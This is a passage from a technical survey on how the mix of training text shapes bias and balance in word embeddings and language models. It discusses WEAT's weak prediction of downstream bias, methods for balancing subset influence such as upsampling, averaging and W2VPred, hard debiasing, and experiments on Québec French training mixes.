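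They generated 45 embeddings, more than twice as many data points as the earlier study had. When altering the corpus, they kept each targeted sentence with a fixed probability, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, which gave them a smooth range from weak to strong stereotypes. The rank correlations between WEAT and application bias were as follows, with each range covering precision, recall and F1 (a combination of the two):

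| Application test and word lists | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, matching lists | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Coreference, standard WEAT lists | −0.16 to 0.11 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech by gender, matching lists | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.14 to 0.21 |
| Hate speech by dialect, matching lists | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.23 to 0.09 |

For coreference, this is close to a reversal of the earlier finding. Katô and Miyao attribute it to the matching lists, but the two coreference rows also use different embeddings. They strengthened or weakened stereotypes about the jobs in WinoBias for the first row, and about words related to careers, maths, science, family and the arts for the second. If the second set of changes hardly moved *physician* or *secretary*, the coreference program's output probably changed little too, leaving little change for any score to predict. Scoring the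 same embeddings with both sets of lists would show how much the choice of lists matters.

The first row is still good evidence that vectors can affect behaviour. When the researchers changed the vectors but kept the program and its labelled data the same, the program's treatment of pronouns changed too. The row is weaker evidence that WEAT could rank embeddings from different corpora, because those embeddings differ in many more ways than how close *physician* is to *he*.

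Even when WEAT was zero, the program's F1 score was about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences than on the others. The labelled training texts may have contributed to this gap, since the program can learn from them that physicians are usually men, whatever the vectors are like. Katô and Miyao therefore warn against replacing the application test with WEAT.

The results for hate speech are weak but may not be pure noise. If vectors place one group's words closer to hateful words, a detector should flag more of that group's tweets, raising recall and lowering precision for that group. Katô and Miyao make this prediction and say that the results don't match it well. Yet with matching lists, all eight correlations for precision and recall have the predicted sign. These correlations are not independent, because precision usually falls when recall rises, and only one was statistically significant.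 A small effect seems possible, but it would be of little use for predicting what a particular detector will do.

Katô and Miyao suggest that the tasks differ in how much they depend on single words. WinoBias tests whether a program links *physician* to *he*, which is nearly what WEAT measures. A tweet can contain a hateful word without being hateful, so a detector has to use the rest of the tweet too.

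Similar problems occur with language models. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), the correlation between the two kinds of measurement fell to almost nothing ($r^2 = 0.025$) when they used different datasets. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that association scores can change while behaviour stays the same.

### Experiments that change the corpus

Most of these experiments create skewed vectors artificially. *Bias in word embeddings* (Papakyriakopoulos et al., 2020) instead used real sources, comparing GloVe vectors trained on all of German Wikipedia with vectors trained on Facebook and Twitter content about Germany's six main political parties. The Wikipedia vectors had stronger stereotypes, such as links between women and nursing. The social media vectors had more prejudice, meaning links between some groups and negative words.

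One classifier, trained on word vectors to label single words as positive or negative, was tested on first names typical of nine groups, including German, Turkish, Polish and Arabic names. A name should be neutral, but the classifier tended to score German names as positive and foreign names as negative. Differences between men and women also passed from the vectors into the classifier unchanged.

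This shows that bias can pass through a classifier, but the test makes that easy, because training a linear classifier on positive and negative words and then applying it to names is nearly the same as WEAT's comparison of names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Katô and Miyao used a very similar procedure, the Relative Negative Sentiment Bias, to measure bias in the embedding itself, and its correlations with bias in hate-speech detection were small. Foreign names are also presumably rarer in German text, and Valentini and colleagues showed that word frequency alone can shift scores of this kind.

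In a second experiment, closer to a real application, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues trained detectors of sexist comments on equal numbers of sexist and non-sexist comments from the parties' Facebook pages. The detectors used random vectors, the Wikipedia vectors, the social media vectors, or vectors trained on the sexist comments. They worked better the more closely the bias in the vectors resembled the bias in the comments. The best detector reached 92% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It used the vectors trained on the sexist comments, could adjust them during training, and was tested only on comments whose words all had vectors.

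Here, the choice of corpus affected an application, and more biased vectors made it better at finding sexism. But vectors trained on the comments also capture their slang, spelling and subject matter. A comparison with vectors from equally informal but less sexist text would help separate the effect of the bias from that of the general fit to the task.

Small changes to a corpus can alter individual predictions too. For *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings* (2020), Leszczynski, May and colleagues trained embeddings on copies of Wikipedia from 2017 and 2018, each about 4.5 billion tokens. They used the frozen vectors to train sentiment classifiers and programs that find names of people, places and organisations. On one sentiment task, 15% of predictions could change after the corpus grew by 1%.

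That 15% is the share of predictions that changed, and predictions can change without becoming less accurate overall. If two sentiment classifiers are equally accurate and disagree on 15% of texts, the second corrects the first on 7.5% and makes new mistakes on another 7.5%. Some of the changes are also random variation from retraining, and the changes may affect all groups of users equally.

Neighbour overlap, which Brandl and colleagues used to measure corpus-composition bias, was among the best predictors of how many of a downstream system's predictions would change. It does not indicate who benefits from those changes.

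Brandl and colleagues did not test an application, so their influence gaps do not directly measure errors in a system built on the joint vectors.

A Stuttgart master's thesis, *Evaluating methods of improving the distribution of data across users* (Milovanovic, 2023), comes closer to testing the effect of a lopsided corpus. Milovanovic trained skip-gram on a collection of tweets in which some users wrote far more than others, and on filtered versions of it, then tested the vectors on judging word similarity and detecting changes in meaning. No filter significantly improved the results on either task, but some gave comparable results with far fewer tokens.

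Filtering changes the balance between users and shrinks the corpus, so a benefit from better balance could have offset the loss of text. The deleted tweets may equally have been of little use. Comparing each filtered corpus with a random sample of the same size would separate the two explanations. Both tasks test the vectors, not a system that makes decisions about people, and an average score could hide an improvement for the users who tweet least.

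### What task training can override

The usual reply to worries about skewed vectors is that task training will correct them. A classifier can learn from the labels that *sick* is praise, regardless of how the word was used in the corpus. The results for hate speech fit this view, since large changes in WEAT had little consistent effect and a tweet's label depends on much more than a few associations.

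Task training can also undo a correction. Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues tried two ways of removing bias from their sentiment classifier. They first adjusted the vectors of words that ought to be neutral so that they pointed toward neither positive nor negative sentiment. This reduced the bias, but the classifier learned to use other associations that the adjustment had left in place. Correcting the classifier's own weights worked much better, and the researchers concluded that correcting the vectors alone is insufficient. The classifier's use of other associations could help explain why WEAT predicts so little, since WEAT measures only one pattern in the vectors and a classifier can use any of them.

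Task training also needs suitable data to override the corpus. A usage that is rare in the corpus will often be rare among the labelled examples, especially if both come from the same websites. Task training then has little evidence about the people whose usage the vectors represent worst. Labels can also introduce bias. If annotators mistake harmless tweets in African-American English for abuse, a detector trained on their labels will learn the mistake, even if its vectors are perfectly balanced.

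The best evidence that the corpus can lower a downstream system's accuracy comes from comparing text from different time periods. Carlson and colleagues' updated GloVe vectors clearly improved the recognition of names in recent news when the vectors had 50 dimensions, but hardly at all when they had 300. With the longer vectors, the labelled data could apparently compensate for most of the effect of outdated text, though the newer corpus also differed in ways other than its date.

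A similar experiment could test regional varieties. A researcher could mix American and British tweets in proportions of 9:1, 1:1 and 1:9, keep the total size constant, and train several embeddings on each mixture. If the labelled data and the type of classifier also stayed the same, any consistent change in accuracy for British users would come from the corpus. Repeating the experiment with more British examples in the labelled data would show how much task training can compensate. The main obstacle is a lack of suitable test data. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues point out that very few labelled datasets record which group a text comes from or concerns.

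## Ways to balance the influence of subsets

A developer who wants a more balanced embedding can change the training text, change what the training program optimises, or combine finished embeddings. Brandl and colleagues tried all three on their *New York Times* and Wikipedia corpora. The influence gap is the overlap with the smaller subset's embedding minus the overlap with the larger one's. No method closed this gap while keeping the quality of ordinary joint training.

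| Method | *Times* gap | *Times* mean overlap | *Times* analogies | Wikipedia gap | Wikipedia mean overlap | Wikipedia analogies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | −0.21 | 0.31 | 20.91 | −0.27 | 0.41 | 69.13 |
| Upsampling | −0.08 | 0.26 | 23.48 | −0.15 | 0.38 | 69.13 |
| Plain average | −0.21 | 0.34 | 15.31 | −0.22 | 0.43 | 62.20 |
| Concatenation | −0.09 | 0.34 | 16.03 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 61.71 |
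| PCA | −0.08 | 0.32 | 13.52 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 57.10 |
| Weighted average | −0.01 | 0.31 | 14.10 | −0.01 | 0.42 | 57.56 |
| Optimisation, τ = 10 | −0.16 | 0.29 | 18.69 | −0.20 | 0.38 | 63.01 |
| Optimisation, τ = 100 | −0.14 | 0.30 | 16.28 | −0.19 | 0.38 | 62.25 |
| Optimisation, τ = 1,000 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 14.20 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 57.38 |

The mean overlap is the average of the overlaps with the two subset embeddings. The analogy score is the percentage of questions for which the right word was among the ten nearest. Mean overlap matters because even an embedding of random vectors would have a gap of about zero, since it would share almost no neighbours with either subset.

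### Repeating the smaller subset

Upsampling repeats the smaller subset's text until the two subsets are the same length. For the *Times* corpus, this means using each article from the 1990s nearly twice on average. The gap shrank from −0.21 to −0.08, and the analogy score rose slightly. On Wikipedia, the gap shrank from −0.27 to −0.15 and the score stayed the same.

Most of the improvement came from the larger subset losing influence. In the *Times* corpus, overlap with the later period fell from 0.42 to 0.30, while overlap with the 1990s rose only from 0.20 to 0.22. On Wikipedia, overlap with politics fell from 0.55 to 0.45, and overlap with the arts rose from 0.27 to 0.30. The balanced embedding therefore hardly represents the 1990s and the arts any better than before. Brandl and colleagues report the drop in mean overlap but don't explain it.

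Upsampling still requires the fewest resources and is the only method that did not lower the analogy scores. It also needs no change to the training program.

### Merging finished embeddings

The other methods start from embeddings trained separately on each subset. If $U_s$ and $U_l$ hold the vectors from the smaller and the larger subset, the plain average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(U_s + U_l)$. Concatenation joins a word's two 50-dimensional vectors end to end into one 100-dimensional vector. Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces the joined vectors to 50 dimensions by keeping the directions in which they vary most.

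Brandl and colleagues took these three methods from *Single or Multiple?* (Goikoetxea, Agirre and Soroa, 2016), which combined vectors trained on ordinary text with vectors based on WordNet, a dictionary-like database of word relations. However, Goikoetxea and colleagues use "averaging" to mean averaging the two cosine similarities for each pair of words, rather than the vectors themselves. This raised the correlation with human judgements of similarity by 8.2 points, while averaging the vectors raised it by only 4.2, concatenation by 8.4 and PCA by 8.9.

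The weighted average gives the smaller subset more say:

$$U_{\text{wavg}} = 0.65\,U_s + 0.35\,U_l$$

Each subset's weight is roughly the other subset's share of the corpus. It is not obvious why these weights should work. A plain average already gives the two separately trained embeddings equal weight, but it left gaps of −0.21 and −0.22. This may be because the larger subset has longer vectors, which would dominate the average. Dev, Hassan and Phillips (2018), in *Closed Form Word Embedding Alignment*, observe that longer vectors tend to be based on more data.

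Noise may also contribute to the gap, because it lowers the smaller subset's overlap more than the larger one's. If it does, a method that forces the gap to zero gives the smaller subset's usage more than equal influence. The random-split control would help show whether this has happened here.

The weighted average narrowed the gap to −0.01 in both corpora, but the analogy score fell from 20.91 to 14.10 on the *Times* corpus and from 69.13 to 57.56 on Wikipedia. Comparison with the plain average shows that most of the loss came from training on the subsets separately and merging afterwards. On the *Times* corpus, this accounted for 5.6 of the 6.8 lost points, and the unequal weights accounted for the other 1.2. On Wikipedia, merging accounted for 6.9 points and the weights for 4.6.

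It makes sense that the weights lowered the score more on Wikipedia, because the arts vectors scored only 36.69 by themselves and the politics vectors 62.12. The weighted average did worse than the politics vectors alone. Part of this is due to the test, which favours political topics. An average can also score below its better source when the other source is poor. In *Frustratingly Easy Meta-Embedding*, Coates and Bollegala (2018) averaged GloVe vectors that scored 68.7% on analogies with an older set that scored 15.0%, and the result scored 49.5%.

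Concatenation deserves more attention than Brandl and colleagues give it. It removed more than half of the gap on the *Times* corpus and more than three-quarters on Wikipedia, with a higher mean overlap than joint training. Its analogy scores were better than the weighted average's when the ten nearest neighbours counted, but worse when only the nearest word did. It also doubles the length of the vectors.

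### Does averaging require alignment?

Separately trained embeddings are randomly rotated relative to one another. Brandl and colleagues average such embeddings but do not describe aligning them first. Rettenmeier argues that averaging without alignment does not give meaningful results, but Coates and Bollegala found that it can work surprisingly well.

Their explanation starts from the distance between two words. Let $E_s$ be the distance between the words in one embedding and $E_l$ the distance in the other. With weight $w$ on the first embedding, the squared distance in the average is

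$$w^2 E_s^2 + (1-w)^2 E_l^2 + 2w(1-w)\,E_s E_l \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two difference vectors. If the embeddings have unrelated rotations, this angle is usually close to 90 degrees and the last term nearly vanishes. Words that are close in both embeddings are then close in the average too. The result approximates concatenation, which makes the last term exactly zero.

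Coates and Bollegala measured the angles for 200,000 random word pairs in each of three pairs of embeddings and found an average of about 90 degrees, with a standard deviation of about 6. Separately, GloVe and word2vec vectors scored 68.7% and 67.1% on analogies. Averaging them raised the score to 73.8%, and concatenating them raised it to 75.5%. *A Survey on Word Meta-Embedding Learning* (2022) concludes that averaging does not consistently beat concatenation, especially where the angles are not close to 90 degrees.

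Those vectors had 300 dimensions and Brandl and colleagues used 50, so the leftover term should be larger in their case. For random directions in 50 dimensions, $\cos\theta$ has a standard deviation of 0.14. If the two distances are equal and the two weights are equal, the squared distance between two words typically shifts by 14%, which is enough to reorder a list of neighbours. Without alignment, the formula also squares the weights, so 0.65 and 0.35 count as 3.4 to 1 instead of 1.9 to 1.

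The published overlaps don't quite fit this account. If the rotations were unrelated, the plain average should have about the same neighbours as concatenation, with some accuracy lost to noise. But on Wikipedia, the average overlapped more with politics than concatenation did (0.54 against 0.45) and less with the arts (0.32 against 0.39). Noise alone would have lowered both. The two embeddings may have been partly aligned from the start, for instance if both runs began from the same random vectors. The two methods may also have scaled the vectors differently. The paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

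Alignment would probably help. If one rotates the smaller subset's embedding onto the larger one's with a rotation $Q$ before averaging,

$$U = w\,U_s Q + (1-w)\,U_l$$

whatever the two embeddings agree on points the same way and adds up. Dev and colleagues averaged three pairs of embeddings after alignment, and the result beat both sources in 17 of 18 comparisons. *Linear Ensembles of Word Embedding Models* (2017) reports similar gains for Estonian, and found that a pure rotation worked better than a transformation that could also stretch the vectors. *Learning Geometric Word Meta-Embeddings* (2020) treats unaligned averaging as the special case in which the rotation does nothing.

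Rettenmeier found that averaging aligned embeddings from repeated runs has the side effect of raising cosine similarities. The average of two vectors that are not quite parallel is shorter than the vectors themselves, and dividing by this shorter length raises the cosine. In his experiments, the mean cosine rose by 1% to 22%, while random variation fell by about a quarter.

Alignment can be avoided altogether by averaging similarities, as Goikoetxea and colleagues did. If every vector has length 1, this is the same as concatenation. The weighted version is

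$$\text{sim}(a,b) = w\cos_s(a,b) + (1-w)\cos_l(a,b)$$

and concatenating the vectors after multiplying them by $\sqrt{w}$ and $\sqrt{1-w}$ gives exactly this similarity. Brandl and colleagues tested only unweighted concatenation. Since that came within 0.09 of closing the gap, a small extra weight on the smaller subset might have closed it with less damage than the weighted average did.

### Optimising for quality and balance together

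The most elaborate proposal in Brandl and colleagues' paper tries to combine the quality of joint training with the balance of the weighted average. It minimises

$$\sum_{i,j} f(Y_{ij})\left(u_i \cdot u_j - \log Y_{ij}\right)^2 + \tau\,\lVert U - U_{\text{wavg}} \rVert^2$$

Here $Y$ is the table of co-occurrence counts for the whole corpus and $f$ is GloVe's weight for each pair. The first term rewards vectors that reproduce the counts. The second penalises distance from the weighted average, and $\tau$ sets how much that distance matters. Each number in the result must also lie between the corresponding numbers in the joint embedding and the weighted average:

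$$U = A \odot U_{\text{joint}} + (1 - A) \odot U_{\text{wavg}}$$

$A$ holds a separate mixing proportion for every number in the table, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

In Brandl and colleagues' results, changing $\tau$ trades balance against quality. No single setting achieves both aims, although they conclude that the method does, with a lower mean overlap as the drawback. With $\tau$ at 1,000, the gaps are −0.01 and −0.04, but the analogy scores of 14.20 and 57.38 are practically those of the weighted average. With $\tau$ at 10, the scores recover to 18.69 and 63.01, still below joint training, and the gaps widen to −0.16 and −0.20.

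In both corpora, upsampling gives a smaller gap and a higher analogy score than the optimisation at its two weaker settings, $\tau = 10$ and $\tau = 100$. Its mean overlap is lower than theirs on the *Times* corpus and the same on Wikipedia.

The design may explain some of the disappointing results. Mixing individual numbers from two embeddings makes sense only if their coordinates correspond, so the lack of an alignment step matters more here than in plain averaging. The first term also omits GloVe's constants and separate context vectors. The joint embedding relied on both during training, so its word vectors alone fit the simplified formula poorly. Brandl and colleagues call the results preliminary and suggest removing the restriction on $U$.

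### One weight cannot suit every word

All these methods apply the same correction to every word, although the subsets' shares differ from word to word. Repeating the British text nine times balances the invented corpus of American and British English, with the following effect:

| | British share before | British share after |
|---|---|---|
| *pants* | 10% | 50% |
| *queue* | 80% | 97% |

*Pants* is now balanced, but *queue* leans even further toward British usage. To balance *queue*, one would have to repeat the American text four times instead.

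In the *Times* corpus, for example, *war* had a gap of −0.4 in the joint embedding, based on lists of five neighbours. In the weighted average, its nearest neighbours are *vietnam*, *ii*, *persian*, *gulf* and *era*, which include four from the 1990s and two from the later period. Its gap is now +0.4, although the average over all words is almost zero. A mean gap of zero can therefore hide large gaps in both directions for individual words. Brandl and colleagues don't report how widely the gap varies between words.

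One could give each word its own weight, multiplying the British counts by 9 for *pants* and by a quarter for *queue*. But every co-occurrence count belongs to two words. When *pants* occurs near *queue* in a British text, the count would need a multiplier of 9 for *pants* and a quarter for *queue*. A program could apply the target word's multiplier, since word2vec and GloVe keep separate vectors for targets and contexts. Rare words would still be a problem, because a word with 3 British occurrences and 3,000 American ones would need a multiplier of 1,000, and three sentences would then determine half of its meaning.

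*A Simple Regularization-based Algorithm for Learning Cross-Domain Word Embeddings* (2019) describes a method that trains word vectors on one domain, then on a second while keeping each shared word's vector close to its earlier value. The strength of this constraint varies by word, depending on the word's relative frequency in both domains. The method is meant to improve vectors for the second domain rather than equalize the domains' influence, but a balancing method could similarly give a subset more weight for words that it covers well.

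### Keeping a vector for each subset

A system that knows where a text comes from can use a British vector for *pants* in British text and an American one elsewhere. However, training each subset's embeddings separately gives small subsets poor vectors. *Domain-Specific Word Embeddings with Structure Prediction* (Brandl, Lassner and colleagues, 2022) presents W2VPred, a method that trains all the subset embeddings at once and shares information between them.

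For each subset $t$, it looks for a table of vectors $U_t$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y_t - U_t U_t^{\top} \rVert^2 + \tau\,\lVert D \rVert + \lambda \sum_{t'} W_{t,t'}\, D_{t,t'}, \qquad D_{t,t'} = \lVert U_t - U_{t'} \rVert^2$$

The table $Y_t$ holds the subset's own PMI values, with negative values set to zero, so the first term fits the vectors to that subset's text. $D_{t,t'}$ measures how far apart two subsets' embeddings are. The second term discourages large distances in general, and the third pulls each pair of embeddings together with strength $W_{t,t'}$. This pull puts all the embeddings in the same coordinates, so they need no alignment afterwards.

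W2VPred learns the strengths during training. After each step it sets them in proportion to the inverse of the distance:

$$W_{t,t'} = \frac{1/D_{t,t'}}{\sum_{k \neq t} 1/D_{t,k} + \sum_{k \neq t'} 1/D_{k,t'}}$$

Subsets with similar usage therefore share more, and a subset with unusual usage keeps more of its own character.

The learned strengths can reveal properties of a corpus. In a collection of philosophy articles from Wikipedia, W2VPred grouped *Epistemologists*, *Moral Philosophers*, *Philosophers of Art* and *History of Logic*, which belong to four different branches. Almost all the articles in these categories were biographies, so they shared a style. In the *New York Times*, 2006 stood out from the surrounding years because much of that year's text was missing.

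In a larger Wikipedia collection covering 16 fields from chemistry to law, the neighbours of *power* included *generator* and *inverter* in the natural sciences, and *control* and *supreme* in the humanities. GloVe's single vector for *power* had *control*, *supply* and *capacity* as its nearest neighbours, while the neighbours of skip-gram's vector related more to electricity.

To get a general vector for each word, the 2022 paper averages the subset vectors. It compares these averages on the standard analogy questions with GloVe vectors trained on all the text together:

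| Corpus | GloVe, nearest word | W2VPred, nearest word | GloVe, ten nearest | W2VPred, ten nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, by year | 9.40 | 10.28 | 33.58 | 41.88 |
| Wikipedia, 16 fields | 6.33 | 11.82 | 32.58 | 56.40 |
| Wikipedia, 15 philosophy categories | 2.59 | 4.37 | 24.19 | 41.75 |

W2VPred did better on all three corpora, so averaging vectors from many subsets need not lower quality as it did in the 2020 experiments. W2VPred's vectors share coordinates and influence one another during training, which could account for the difference.

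But the comparison changes several things at once. W2VPred factorises PMI tables instead of fitting GloVe's objective, and an average of many embeddings tends to beat a single one. The researchers also chose $\tau$ and $\lambda$ by analogy scores on other parts of the corpora and don't mention a similar search for GloVe. GloVe scored 32.58 here, less than half the 69.13 it reached in the 2020 experiments with far fewer Wikipedia articles. The two sets of articles differ in topic and preparation, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the GloVe baseline may be weak. Training the same PMI method on the pooled text would show how much the separate subsets contribute.

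The general vectors are plain averages, so every subset counts equally, whatever its size. In the philosophy collection, *Philosophers of Art* has 30 articles and *Cognition* has 8,504, but both have the same weight. The 2022 paper doesn't measure influence gaps, so it is unclear whether the averages resemble each subset equally.

Separate vectors have their own drawbacks. A larger $\lambda$ helps subsets with little text by making their vectors more like those of the other subsets, which can erase the differences one wanted to keep. Gillani and Levy's pooled model of the twentieth century had a similar problem. Separate vectors also require the application to identify which subset a new text belongs to. This is easy for a year or a newspaper section but harder for an anonymous review. For author gender, it may require guessing something the author would rather keep private.

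### Removing or down-weighting documents

The methods described so far address corpus-composition bias. Other methods target stereotype associations and leave the balance between subsets largely unchanged.

Deleting the documents that contribute most to a stereotype can reverse a WEAT score, as Brunet and colleagues showed. McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, keeps every document but changes how much each one counts. The name comes from the historian's practice of trusting some sources less than others. The method first estimates each document's differential bias $\beta_k$, the amount by which the document raises the WEAT score. It then adjusts the co-occurrence counts:

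$$X' = X - \beta_k X_k$$

where $X_k$ holds the counts from document $k$. A document that raises the score loses some weight, and one that lowers it has a negative $\beta_k$ and gains some. The method then updates the vectors of the WEAT words to fit the new counts.

On Simple English Wikipedia, the score linking men with science fell 20%, from 0.577 to 0.461. The score for a harmless association, between musical instruments and pleasant words, fell 7%, from 1.04 to 0.964. Brunet and colleagues got a much larger reduction in the science score on the same kind of corpus by deleting just 30 articles. The weighting probably has such a small effect because a single document's differential bias is tiny. If a document raises the score by 0.01, the formula removes only 1% of its counts. Multiplying every $\beta_k$ by a constant would strengthen the effect but make the approximation behind the estimates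 less reliable.

McGovern reports an analogy score of about 35% both before and after applying the method. This is little evidence about quality, because the method changes only the vectors of the words in the bias test, and most analogy questions include none of those words. Other words related to science and gender also keep their original vectors. McGovern points out that one has to repeat the whole procedure for every new bias test.

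Down-weighting changes the mix of texts, but it selects texts by their effect on a score. It might reduce the weight of a few obituaries of male astronomers without shifting the learned meaning of *pants* away from American usage.

### Subtracting a gender direction

The best-known correction works on finished vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed it in 2016 under the name hard debiasing. Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, tested it for the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom. It has three steps:

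1. Take pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as *woman* and *man* or *she* and *he*, and subtract one vector from the other. The main direction that these differences share is the gender direction $g$, scaled to length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every word that ought to be neutral, such as *doctor*: $v' = v - (v \cdot g)\,g$.
3. Adjust the gendered pairs so that every neutral word is equally far from both members.

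After this, *doctor* is no closer to *man* than to *woman*. Dwyer and colleagues applied the procedure to six embeddings, including GloVe and word2vec, for six characteristics in turn: gender, age, ethnicity, region, disability and socioeconomic background. They then used each embedding to complete 95 analogies and judged the answers.

| | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
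|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 17 | 33 | 33 | 66 |
| word2vec | 19 | 30 | 22 | 51 |
| spaCy | 24 | 37 | 26 | 53 |

The other three embeddings, from contextual models, also produced more biased and more wrong answers after correction. Some embeddings produced the same answer repeatedly. For example, the corrected spaCy vectors produced *unemployed* for ten of the fifteen questions about rich and poor.

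This makes the method look bad, but it is not a fair test of removing gender alone, because Dwyer and colleagues removed six directions one after another and the later ones were doubtful. For instance, they defined region partly by *north* and *south*, which mean different things around the world. Outside GPT-2, no direction accounted for more than 40% of the variation between its word pairs. Across all six embeddings, biased answers about gender fell from 15 to 14, while those about disability rose from 28 to 78. By contrast, WEAT scores mostly fell where the embeddings had initially shown a significant stereotype.

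Stronger evidence suggests that the correction hides gender information without removing it. Following a 2019 study by Gonen and Goldberg, Dwyer and colleagues took the 5,000 words most strongly associated with men or women before the correction. They trained a simple classifier on the corrected vectors of 1,000 of these words, then used it to predict which gender the other 4,000 had been associated with. With GloVe, it was right 92% of the time. *Nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*, but it is still close to other words that were closer to *she* before the correction.

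Some of what remains may be legitimate. *Ballerina* belongs near other dance words regardless of any gender association. The test also used only the most strongly gendered words, which are the easiest to guess. Still, a classifier built on the corrected vectors could use the same clues.

A similar subtraction could not fix corpus-composition bias, because the bias shifts different words in different directions. A corpus that leans American moves *pants* toward trousers and *queue* toward computers. Subtracting one shared direction might remove a general signal of American spelling and topics, but it could not restore the British meaning of *pants*.

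### What mix to aim for

Using the influence gap to measure balance assumes that the subsets should have equal influence. Brandl and colleagues mention two situations that call for different targets. Someone adding several small newspapers to a large European and American collection may want more cultural diversity, while someone adapting general vectors to a small, specialised task may want the small subset to have more than half of the influence.

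The choice depends partly on whose errors matter. Suppose that two groups use a word differently and that their vectors lie a distance $d$ apart. Suppose also that the harm to a group grows with the square of the distance between its vector and the shared one. If group $k$ accounts for a fraction $p_k$ of the word's uses in the application, the vector with the lowest average harm is

$$v = \sum_k p_k\, v_k$$

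With a 90:10 split, the majority's squared error is then 0.01$d^2$ and the minority's is 0.81$d^2$, an average of 0.09$d^2$. Equal influence puts the vector at the midpoint, where each group's error is 0.25$d^2$. This nearly triples the average error but cuts the minority's by more than two-thirds. The midpoint also minimizes the error for the worse-off group. These figures are a simplification, since real harm won't follow squared distance exactly.

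Giving subsets equal influence works well when they have an equal claim to be represented, as two dialects might in a dictionary project. However, the result depends on how the corpus is divided. Splitting British text into English, Scottish and Welsh subsets would triple the weight of British usage relative to American without adding any text. Equal weighting also amplifies the noise in very small subsets.

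Population shares avoid the boundary problem, because the shares of England, Scotland and Wales add up to that of Britain. They also correct for who publishes on the web, which was the purpose of Dunn and Adams's population-balanced corpora. But someone has to decide whom to count, for example everyone who speaks the language or only those online. And a group that makes up 2% of the population would still have almost no influence on words that everyone uses.

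For a particular application, the most sensible target is usually the way its intended users use words. A bank in Leeds, for example, has little reason to give British and American usage equal weight. Dwyer and colleagues likewise argue that bias needs to be evaluated for each specific use. Developers should base each subset's share on the people the system is meant to serve, not just on its current users. People will use a system less if it works badly for them, and a mix based on its logs will then represent them even less.

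Publishers of general-purpose vectors don't know who the end users will be. They could release aligned vectors and word counts for each subset, so that developers can choose how to combine them for their own users and explain that choice.

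## Corpus composition in large language models

Like word2vec, a large language model starts from a table with one vector per token (a word or part of a word). Each of the model's many layers then adjusts every vector to fit the surrounding text. By the last layer, the American and British uses of *pants* can have separate vectors, so the averaging theorem for static vectors no longer applies.

The mix of training text can still matter. If a passage gives no clue to the intended usage, the model usually defaults to the one most common in training. A rare language variety also supplies few examples, so the model may predict and interpret it less well.

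### How context selects a usage

A language model learns to predict the next token from the text before it. Imagine one that has learned every subset of its corpus perfectly but has no label to show which subset a passage comes from. After a passage $x$, the best probability it can give to a next word $c$ is

$$P(c|x) = \sum_k a_k(x)\, P_k(c|x), \qquad a_k(x) = \frac{s_k\, P_k(x)}{\sum_j s_j\, P_j(x)}$$

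Here $s_k$ is subset $k$'s share of the corpus, and $P_k$ stands for probabilities within that subset. The weights have the same form as the subset shares that govern a static vector, but they depend on the whole passage instead of one word.

In the invented corpus that is 90% American and 10% British, the American use of *pants* has a weight of 90% if the preceding words are equally common in both varieties. If the passage also contains *colour*, a spelling 50 times as common in British text, the odds shift from 9 to 1 for the American use to 50 to 9 for the British use. The British use then has a weight of 85%, and a second, independent clue of the same strength raises it above 99%.

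The same formula limits what a small subset can lose. A British passage has a probability of at least $s_B P_B(x)$ under the mixture, so

$$-\log P(x) \le -\log P_B(x) + \log \frac{1}{s_B}$$

The left side is the model's loss on the passage, in nats. When the British share is a tenth, a perfect mixed model's total loss on the passage is at most 2.3 nats higher than a perfect British model's, whatever the passage's length. Over 500 tokens, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. If a model predicts long passages much better in one variety than in another, the gap must therefore have some other cause, such as too few examples of one variety, or text that is harder for any model to predict.

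### Experiments that change the mix

The most direct test of corpus composition is to train the same model on different mixes of text. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Khan, Khoury and Kosseim (2026) did this for Québec French. They took nine existing models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained a small add-on to each with 30 million tokens of Québec text. The formal part of their corpus contains literature, encyclopedia articles and news, while the informal part comes mostly from web forums. In the main test, the model has to pick the meaning of each of 4,633 Québec expressions from ten choices.

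CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, gained the most:

| Extra training text | Literature (millions of tokens) | Score on Québec expressions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 27.5 |
| All formal | 8.8 | 35.7 |
| 75% formal | 6.6 | 33.9 |
| Half and half | 4.4 | 33.7 |
| 25% formal | 2.2 | 32.2 |
| All informal | 0 | 28.2 |

The score rises with the amount of literature. When Khan and colleagues replaced the literature in the full mix with other sources, the score was 28.3, almost the same as for the informal mix, which also contains no literature. Removing the encyclopedia articles, which make up twice as much of the corpus as literature does, made no difference. Doubling the half-and-half mix to 60 million tokens added 0.1 points.

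Every mix came entirely from Québec, so genre mattered more here than region. The literature is all out-of-copyright books, and the researchers suggest that its older vocabulary suits the traditional expressions in the test. Forum text might well do better on a test of current slang.

Informal text lowered the score on Québec expressions in eight of the nine models, by about 4 points on average, but raised the score on a matching test of standard French expressions in all nine. Someone who checked only the standard test would conclude that the training had worked. Even formal text didn't help the strongest models, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B lost 1.4 and 2.2 points. Scores for Québec grammar moved by 2 points at most. CroissantLLM made gains with formal text, but its score for reading comprehension in standard French fell from 56.2 to 37.7, though that test has just 178 questions.

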